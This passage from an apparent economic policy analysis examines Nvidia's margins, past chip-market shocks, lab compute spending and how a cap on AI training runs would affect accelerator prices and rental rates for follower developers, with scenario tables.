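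The annual accounts show a similar pattern. Inventory write-downs, less the benefit of selling inventory written down earlier, reduced Nvidia's gross margin by 0.9 percentage points in fiscal 2022 and 7.5 points in fiscal 2023. Without these effects, the margin would have fallen only from 65.8% to 64.4%.

Nvidia doesn't report a gross margin for gaming alone, which weakens this evidence. By October 2022, gaming had shrunk to 27% of its revenue, so even a 10-point fall in the gaming margin would have lowered the company's margin by less than three points. Growing sales of more profitable data-center chips could have hidden such a drop. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because the AI boom had begun by July 2023, when the company's margin passed its old level. But the margin was already back to 63.3% after two quarters.

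### The H20

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20, the reduced-performance chip it sold in China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips in stock and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge would have been about $1 billion higher if Nvidia hadn't found other uses for some of the materials.

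Nvidia lost $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, about 15% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. Revenue still grew from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion, and then to $57.0 billion the quarter after. Excluding the charge, Nvidia's margin was already about 71%, and the rest of the recovery probably came from Blackwell, which became cheaper to make as production improved.

A shock like this gives little evidence of how far Nvidia would cut prices to keep customers, because no discount could have made the sales legal. Few buyers elsewhere wanted a deliberately weakened chip, but Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the next quarter. That let it reverse $180 million of the charge.

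The episode shows that losing one group of buyers doesn't necessarily lower prices for the rest. Other customers were waiting for chips, and they bought what the lost buyers would have taken. In the example market with 100 buyers, this is like a few buyers leaving a long queue. Prices could respond very differently if a shock hit all the large buyers at once.

### The memory slump of 2022–2023

Memory makers fared much worse. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make about 95% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and a component of HBM. PC and phone makers had built up large stocks of memory during the pandemic. When their own sales fell in 2022, they stopped ordering, just as the memory makers' new production lines came into use.

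Micron's DRAM revenue fell by 51% in its fiscal year 2023, almost entirely because the average price nearly halved. The volume sold hardly changed. Nvidia did the opposite in gaming, where it protected the price and let volume fall.

The difference comes partly from costs. A memory factory costs billions of dollars whether it runs or not, so each maker wants to keep it running as long as the price covers materials and power. Micron's depreciation, the yearly share of what it paid for its factories and equipment, was about $7.8 billion that year, half of its revenue. Its gross margin was −9%, but it could still bring in more cash than it paid out to make and sell its chips. Nvidia, by contrast, can order less once its existing commitments run out.

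DRAM is also much the same from one maker to another, so if Micron had held its price, its customers would have gone to Samsung. Micron and SK hynix both announced production cuts in late 2022, but Samsung, the largest of the three, did not follow until April 2023. Prices started to rise again in the last quarter of 2023. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won that year, equal to 24% of its revenue of 32.8 trillion won.

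With only three sellers, each could therefore see that they all needed to cut output, but three was still too many to do it quickly. The same three later gained because capacity couldn't grow quickly. Matsuoka reports that DRAM contract prices rose by around 90% in a single quarter at the start of 2026, and new factories won't add much supply until 2027 or 2028.

If demand for accelerators fell sharply, memory would probably fall in cost faster than their other parts. Memory makers usually sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on contracts fixed well in advance, so the fall might take a year or more to reduce the cost of a chip. Nvidia would not have to pass the saving on to its customers.

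### AMD's return to server processors

In early 2017 Intel sold nearly all of the processors in the world's servers. AMD came back into the market that June with its EPYC line. The case resembles the accelerator market, which also has a dominant vendor earning high margins, large cloud companies as the main customers, and a smaller rival that has TSMC make its best chips.

The share figures below are for the last quarter of each year and come from Mercury Research, which counts processor shipments. The margins come from Intel's annual reports. Intel changed the definition of its data-center division in 2022, so the margins for 2021 and 2022 are not quite comparable with the earlier ones.

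| Year | AMD's share of server processors sold | Operating margin of Intel's data-center division | Intel's overall gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.8% | 44% | 62% |
| 2018 | 3.2% | 50% | 62% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 44% | 59% |
| 2020 | 7.1% | 41% | 56% |
| 2021 | 10.7% | 37% | 55% |
| 2022 | 17.6% | 12% | 43% |

Intel's data-center margin rose in 2018, the first full year after AMD's EPYC arrived. Cloud companies were buying so many servers that Intel couldn't make enough processors, and AMD was too small to make up the shortfall. Intel's gross margin fell by six points over the first three years, about what one would expect from Goettler and Gordon's model of the PC market, and didn't collapse until the fifth.

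List prices were just as slow to move. Intel's best mainstream server processor in July 2017 had 28 cores (independent processing units) and cost $10,009. AMD's first EPYC had 32 cores and cost $4,200. Intel's next 28-core model, in April 2019, still cost $10,009. That August AMD launched a 64-core chip for $6,950, and six months later Intel introduced a $3,950 28-core processor that performed nearly as well as its $10,009 model. It worked only in servers with one or two processors, but most servers have no more than two.

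Intel cut the price of a comparable product by 61% only after about two and a half years and a second, clearly better generation of AMD chips. Large customers had surely negotiated discounts before then, using EPYC as a threat. Intel has reacted faster more recently. It launched a 128-core processor at $17,800 in September 2024 and had cut the price to $12,460 by January, just below the $12,984 that AMD charged for its own.

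AMD's most expensive server chip tripled in price between 2017 and 2024, and the company's overall gross margin rose from 34% in 2017 to 48% in 2021. Buyers still gained, because the price per core fell from $131 to $101 and each core became much faster. A successful rival may pass on its advantage to buyers mostly by offering a better chip at a higher price.

Intel's troubles came from manufacturing delays and weaker demand as well as from competition. Its factories were years late in moving to a new manufacturing process, which gave AMD's TSMC-made chips an advantage that good design alone would not have. If Intel's manufacturing had stayed on schedule, AMD might have remained a small competitor with little effect on prices. In 2022 demand for servers weakened, and cloud companies were starting to spend more of their budgets on accelerators and on processors of their own design.

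Nvidia's prices might respond even more slowly, because customers leaving CUDA have to rewrite much more software than those who switched from Intel's processors to EPYC, which runs the same programs. But Nvidia already faces larger rivals, such as Google, than Intel did in 2017, and the biggest buyers have far more reason to switch because of the amounts of money at stake.

Market power explains this episode better than scarcity does. Intel's prices stayed high for two years while customers could order a cheaper alternative, and fell once that alternative was good enough to take a lot of Intel's business. But the 2018 shortage did help Intel by leaving buyers without another supplier, as a shortage helps Nvidia today.

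### Launch prices and performance since 2016

Nvidia's margins rose while its chips were getting more expensive, yet buyers got much more for their money. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined the chips that Nvidia released for data centers from the mid-2000s through 2025. Arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, and launch prices doubled every 5.03 years. Combining the two:

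- Doublings of speed per dollar each year = 1/1.43 − 1/5.03 = 0.50
- Yearly fall in the price of a unit of speed = 1 − 2^(−0.50) = 29%

Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that prices of the best chips rose almost twice as fast as prices across the whole range, so buyers who always bought the newest top model may have gained less.

The prices of complete eight-GPU servers allow a rough check. The first three in the table are Nvidia's launch prices, and the last is IntuitionLabs' range for 2026.

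| Server | Price | Peak 16-bit speed, 10^15 operations a second | Price per 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | $129,000 | 0.17 | $759,000 |
| V100, 2017 | $149,000 | 0.96 | $155,000 |
| A100, 2020 | $199,000 | 2.5 | $80,000 |
| B200, 2026 | $400,000–500,000 | 18 | $22,000–28,000 |

Over the ten years the price of speed fell by an average of 29% a year, which matches the longer record. But it fell by 80% in the first year, when Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small tables of numbers. Since 2017 it has fallen by an average of about 18% a year. Nvidia can't repeat that first step, although it has since made similar gains by using 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The table doesn't include those gains.

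Memory has improved far less. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because launch prices rose, bandwidth per dollar doubled about every ten years. People who train models have therefore gained much more from new chips than people who run them for users.

Prices would have fallen further without Nvidia's margin, so none of this shows that the margin is harmless. If Nvidia's gross margin had stayed at its fiscal 2019 level of 61% and costs were the same, prices today would be 35% lower. With an annual improvement of 29%, buyers make up that difference in about 15 months. With 18%, it takes a little over two years.

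## What a training cap would do to margins and to followers' prices

A cap on the size of single training runs would probably remove only a few percent of the demand for accelerators, because final runs use a small share of the world's chips. A loss that small would shorten the queue for Nvidia's chips without lowering their price. Followers would gain much more if the cap also led AI companies to cut back on experiments, or slowed the growth in AI use. Even then, most of the gain would come from cheaper chip rental rather than cheaper new chips.

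### How AI companies divide their computation

The most detailed breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI spreads the research computing cost over several years, so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted the full $2 billion. About $500 million of the $6.8 billion total, or 7%, went on the final training runs of released models.

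That $500 million is uncertain. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese developers that published accounts before going public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Without one video model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

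The table combines these shares with the companies' spending on serving users.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Final runs, share of all computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | 5%, if the 2024 pattern held |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | less than a third | – |
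| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | 18% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12% |

The even split at OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's stock-market filing put its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

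These are shares of money spent, not of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the better measure for estimating chip demand because an idle chip still has to be bought or rented.

### How much demand a cap would remove

By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five largest labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) used chips equivalent to 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the time, assuming that new chips take three months to install. The five labs therefore used about 38% of running capacity, or 51% if installation takes six months.

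If final runs take 7% of the labs' computation, they take 2.7% of the world's. With the highest figures, 51% for the labs' share of the world's computation and MiniMax's 18% for the final runs' share of a lab's, they take 9% of the world's.

A cap would remove less than this, because it limits the size of runs and not their number. At 40% utilization, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete about 2,200 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year. A lab could spend its old budget for final runs on about a hundred smaller models, if it had a use for them. The effect also depends on what computation counts toward the cap. Denain and Wu include the later stages of training in a final run, but a treaty might not, and it might also exclude the computation used to generate training data.

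New purchases would fall by a larger percentage than the number of chips in use. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the capacity in use at the end of a year was added during that year. If the world needs 2.7% less capacity, it buys 3.9% less that year. If the market had stopped growing and owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, the same 2.7% drop would cut a year's purchases by 13.5%.

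The labs' share of demand is also rising. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year while the world's triples. They would take 30% of the new chips in the first year and use about 80% of all chips within five years. A cap agreed in 2028 could therefore remove a larger share of demand than one agreed now.

### Limits on runs, on research and on chips

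Other kinds of agreement would affect chip prices quite differently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a cap on the share of its chips that a company may use to make its models more capable. Companies would log their workloads and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check them. In their example, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%, and serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51%.

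If all five labs made that change and found no other use for the chips, they would free 46% of their capacity, or about 17% of the world's. That would cut the first year's purchases by about a quarter. But the proposal assumes that most of the freed chips go to customers, who would get about two and a half times as much service. In that case the extra supply would first lower the price of using AI models, and would lower the price of chips only later, if at all.

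A limit on chips themselves could keep their price up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025 that restricts chips as well as training runs. If a treaty halves both demand for chips and the number that factories may make, the price need not fall. A production quota can help sellers as a cartel would, by stopping any of them from expanding. A limit on ownership instead removes buyers while the factories keep running. Permitted buyers should then pay less, but followers might not be among them.

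The estimates below are for a cap on training runs that leaves production and ownership free.

### Where the freed chips would go

Labs would first try to use the chips themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computation, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If a third of that computation served customers, each dollar spent on it brought in about $6. The next customer will probably pay less than the average one, but revenue could fall well below $6 and still cover the dollar spent on computation.

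There also seems to be plenty of demand for chips outside training. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. And a lab that can't train a larger model can let its existing model reason for longer on each question, which takes more chips per answer.

A cap's effect on experiments is harder to predict. It would make the experiments labs run to plan a very large final run pointless. But if every lab has to train at the same size, better methods become the main way to get ahead, and finding them takes experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's figures for how it uses its chips, which Anthropic expects to change if labs coordinate on slowing down.

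The way SpaceX rented out its spare chips is not encouraging for followers. Its AI division, formerly xAI, built a data center in Memphis called Colossus 1 for its own models, then rented all of it to Anthropic. Matsuoka puts the rent at about $1.25 billion a month. He reads such deals as a sign that the companies renting out chips expect to need less computation themselves, but Anthropic, another leading lab, took the capacity at once. SpaceX also rented some other chips to Reflection AI, a much smaller developer.

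Followers would also enter the market as buyers, and the level of the cap determines whether anyone would notice. Suppose 50 followers each want to train at the cap within about four months:

- At 10^25 FLOP, each needs about 1,000 B200s. Together they need 50,000 chips, or 0.2% of the 23.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expects vendors to ship in 2027.
- At 10^27 FLOP, each needs about 100,000. Together they need 5 million chips, or 21% of those shipments.

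Followers also run experiments. At the two Chinese companies, total research computing cost four to eight times as much as the final runs. With experiments included, the 50 followers would still need less than 2% of a year's chips under the lower cap, too few to affect the price. Under the higher cap, they could need more chips than the world makes in a year, which could make them compete with each other for supply. But few could pay for a run that large, which would cost a company that owns its chips about $570 million.

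### Contracts signed before the cap

Both the sellers and the largest buyers have made commitments that a cap would not cancel. Nvidia's supply commitments stood at $279 billion at the end of July 2026, and reports in November put them at $390 billion. Nvidia now expects its sales to grow by 75% in the year to January 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*), which implies sales of roughly $740 billion and direct costs of about $200 billion. At that year's rate, the commitments cover between 16 and 23 months of production, although some may run for longer and suppliers may agree to postpone deliveries.

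Nvidia also had $39.7 billion of inventory in October, nearly twice as much as in January (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Its customers owed it $81.0 billion.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's commitments extend much further into the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts them at $70.7 billion for the 12 months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending. If a cap took effect tomorrow, Anthropic would still owe money for many more chips than it uses now.

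Anthropic can get out of some of its commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of an earlier $895 billion total is conditional or carries a right to terminate. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments that the total leaves out.

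*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computation already took 58% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. A lab in this position has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so it gains from any work that brings in more than the extra cost of doing it. That gives it a reason to sell inference cheaply, or to rent chips to followers if the contracts allow it, rather than leave chips idle.

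### Three scenarios for the price of a chip

The scenarios suppose that a cap removes 5%, 20% or 50% of the demand for new accelerators over a year. Going by the shares above, 5% is a little more than the central estimate for a cap on final runs if nobody reuses the freed chips. A 20% loss would take something like Dean and Larsen's limit on research, again with few customers for the freed chips. Even if all five labs stopped research and training completely, and 60% of their chips stood idle as a result, purchases would fall by only about a third, so a 50% loss would also require investors or users to lose interest.

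The calculation assumes that:

- Nvidia charges $35,000 for a chip that costs it $8,750, which gives its usual margin of 75%.
- At that price, buyers want about 14% more chips than the factories can make. In August customers' plans implied that Nvidia's sales would double next year, and it now expects to supply growth of 75%.
- A 1% cut in price raises the number of chips that buyers want by 1%, an elasticity of 1.
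- Rival vendors' prices move in step with Nvidia's.

The elasticity is a guess, and customers may have exaggerated their plans to get a better place in the queue. The price then follows from

Price = $35,000 × (chips wanted at $35,000 / chips sold)^(1/elasticity)

The price is assumed to stay at $35,000 even if buyers want more chips than Nvidia can sell at that price, in line with Huang's account that Nvidia doesn't raise prices when demand exceeds supply. The last column gives the cost of the example run of 10^25 FLOP to a follower that buys its chips. It is calculated with Matsuoka's formula, changing only the price of the chip.

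| Demand lost | What Nvidia does | Chips sold, as a share of full output | Chip price | Margin on chips sold | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Works through a shorter queue | 100% | $35,000 | 75% | $5.7 million |
| 20% | Holds its price | 91% | $35,000 | 75% | $5.7 million |
| 20% | Cuts sales by half the shortfall | 96% | $33,400 | 74% | $5.6 million |
| 20% | Sells everything | 100% | $32,000 | 73% | $5.5 million |
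| 50% | Holds its price | 57% | $35,000 | 75% | $5.7 million |
| 50% | Cuts sales by half the shortfall | 79% | $25,500 | 66% | $4.9 million |
| 50% | Sells everything | 100% | $20,000 | 56% | $4.4 million |

If demand for Nvidia's chips fell by 5%, buyers would still want 9% more chips than it can supply, so the price would not change. A fall of up to 12–13% would only shorten the queue. A 20% fall would save a follower at most 5% of the cost of its training run. A 50% fall would save it at most 23%, and possibly nothing.

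In the first year, nobody could tell from Nvidia's reported margin which of these responses it had chosen. If it has to pay for a full year's supply anyway, holding its price in the 50% scenario means writing off the unsold chips. Its gross margin after the write-off would be 56%, the same as if it had cut the price to $20,000 and sold them all. On next year's expected volumes, the write-off would be about $87 billion, 19 times the charge for the H20. A sharp fall in Nvidia's margin after a cap would therefore be poor evidence that followers were paying less.

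The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If buyers respond half as strongly to price, Nvidia would have to cut its price to $11,400 to sell everything in the 50% scenario, and the training run would cost $3.6 million. If they respond twice as strongly, the price would only have to fall to $26,500, and the run would cost $5.0 million. But in the first case, Nvidia would earn 43% less revenue by selling everything than by holding its price. A dominant seller therefore has the strongest reason to hold its price under the conditions that could make chips cheapest.

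Whether Nvidia could prevent a fall in prices depends on its rivals. A vendor with a small market share gains more from a price cut than a large one does, since it gives up revenue on fewer existing sales. AMD might therefore cut prices first, or Google might if it had spare TPUs. In past slumps Nvidia restricted supply and mostly held the prices of new products, but it didn't face competitors the size of Google then.

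### Why renters would gain more

Rents would change sooner and by more than chip prices, because owners can't cancel chips that are already running. Matsuoka allows roughly $0.35 an hour for a B200's power and operations, so an owner is better off renting one out at any price above that than leaving it idle.

The same three scenarios free about 3.5%, 14% and 35% of the installed chips, which are smaller shares than for new purchases. With an assumed elasticity of 0.5, each 1% of spare capacity lowers rents by about 2%. Rents do seem to be sensitive to demand. In the spring of 2026 the B200's rent more than doubled in about six weeks, and demand for chips can hardly have doubled in that time. The table starts from the rent of $9.52 an hour reported for late November.

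| Purchases lost | Installed chips freed | B200 rent per hour | Cost of the run to a renter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $9.52 | $29.4 million | – |
| 5% | 3.5% | $8.87 | $27.4 million | 7% |
| 20% | 14% | $7.04 | $21.7 million | 26% |
| 50% | 35% | $4.02 | $12.4 million | 58% |

In the worst slump, a renter saves $17 million on the run, while a follower that buys its chips saves at most $1.3 million. The renter's saving comes out of the cloud companies' profits and doesn't require Nvidia to lower its price. The saving is so large because rents in late 2026 were about five times the cost of owning a chip. At a starting rent of $3.68, the 50% scenario would lower the rent to $1.55, and the run would cost $4.8 million. That rent is below the full cost of ownership but well above running costs.

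The table assumes that the freed chips reach the rental market. If the labs keep them for inference, rents hardly change. The labs' behavior may affect rents a good deal, since Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in rents in the first months of 2026. But the labs' total demand raised rents, and final training runs are only a small part of that demand.

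Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most of the freed chips would therefore be in American data centers. A follower in Europe or India could rent them remotely if it trusted the arrangement, but US export rules would mostly prevent a Chinese follower from doing so.

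### The first two years

The case that a cap would lower followers' prices is strongest soon after it takes effect. Chips ordered before the cap would keep arriving for a year or more, whatever happened to demand. Labs that had ordered chips in order to grow would have some to spare, and some neoclouds would be unable to pay their debts. Lenders who took over the neoclouds' chips would want to sell or rent them quickly. A follower could wait for such a sale, since it only has to finish one run of a fixed size.

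Followers might also get better terms. A small buyer with a single order has no bargaining power when chips are short, but in a slump the seller may offer it a discount, faster delivery or engineering help. SpaceX's reported price cuts in November went to small customers first.

But Nvidia has an incentive to prevent a fire sale, because its guarantees cost it money if falling rents make tenants default. It could also use the capacity it has promised to rent from neoclouds for its own research, or rent that capacity out slowly.

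Growth would also quickly make up a one-off loss of demand. Vendors' quarterly chip additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If demand kept growing at that rate after the cap, it would make up a loss of 5% in about three weeks, 20% in three months and 50% in nine months. A follower hoping for a glut might have less than a year to use it, and government procurement can easily take longer.

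A cap announced well in advance would weaken the effect further, because vendors and cloud companies would order less before it began and the surplus would never build up. Followers would gain most from a sudden, unexpected agreement, but it would also do the most damage to the companies and lenders that had planned for growth.

### After the old contracts end

In the longer run, the cap's effect on the growth of AI use matters more than the chips it frees at the start. Matsuoka's analysis of the industry up to 2030 estimates the effects of weak demand, though it doesn't consider a cap. He assumes that the memory traffic needed to produce each token falls by 30% a year, and that companies carry out the expansion they have announced. Under these assumptions, data centers stay roughly full if the number of tokens doubles each year, but run at about 45% of capacity by 2029 if it grows by only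 50% a year.

If demand grew by 50% a year instead of 100%, it would be 58% lower after three years. A cap that removed almost no demand on its first day could therefore lead to something like the 50% scenario by its third year, if users lost interest in models that had stopped getting much better. A 10^25 FLOP cap could have this effect, because developers trained today's models with far more computation. Users would keep the existing models, but the next ones would have to improve through better methods alone. A higher cap might have little effect on use for years.

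If demand did stagnate, memory would probably become cheap. In Matsuoka's crash scenario, the new memory factories due in 2027 and 2028 open just as demand falls. Before the recent price increases, the memory in a B200 cost Nvidia $3,660. If that cost halved and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price of a $35,000 chip would fall by about $1,800, or 5%. The saving would be larger if memory prices halved from today's higher level.

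Vendors would reduce their orders to match demand. Scarcity would then no longer keep chip prices high, but market power still could. With spare capacity at the factories, a rival with a good design could get as many chips made as it could sell, which it can't do now. That is probably the best argument that a cap would reduce Nvidia's margin in the long run.

A slump would hurt Nvidia's rivals more than Nvidia. If data-center sales fell by 43% at both Nvidia and AMD and neither cut its spending on research, sales and administration, that spending would rise from 8% to 13% of revenue at Nvidia and from 27% to 37% at AMD. Nvidia could easily absorb this, but AMD would have to consider cutting research or giving up on accelerators. New entrants face poor odds even without a slump. Matsuoka gives a company that puts its own chips into a new data center a 25% chance of success and a 41% chance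 of losing money. A cap could therefore end the shortage but leave Nvidia with fewer competitors.

Lower profits might also slow the improvement of chips, which would hurt a follower that planned to wait. If vendors did less research and the cost of a FLOP fell by 20% a year instead of 25%, the 9% discount in the 20% scenario would disappear after about 17 months, and followers buying later would pay more than they would have without the cap. The 43% discount in the 50% scenario would take almost nine years to disappear.

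Research might not slow at all. Nvidia could pay for its present research several times over in every scenario, and it might still want to, because in a market that had stopped growing it would depend on selling upgrades, as Intel does in Goettler and Gordon's model. Its research might change direction, however. If training runs stopped getting larger and more of the revenue came from inference, vendors would have more reason to improve memory than arithmetic speed. Training a model of fixed size depends mainly on arithmetic speed, so followers could benefit less from each new generation of chips, even if chips overall were improving as fast as ever.
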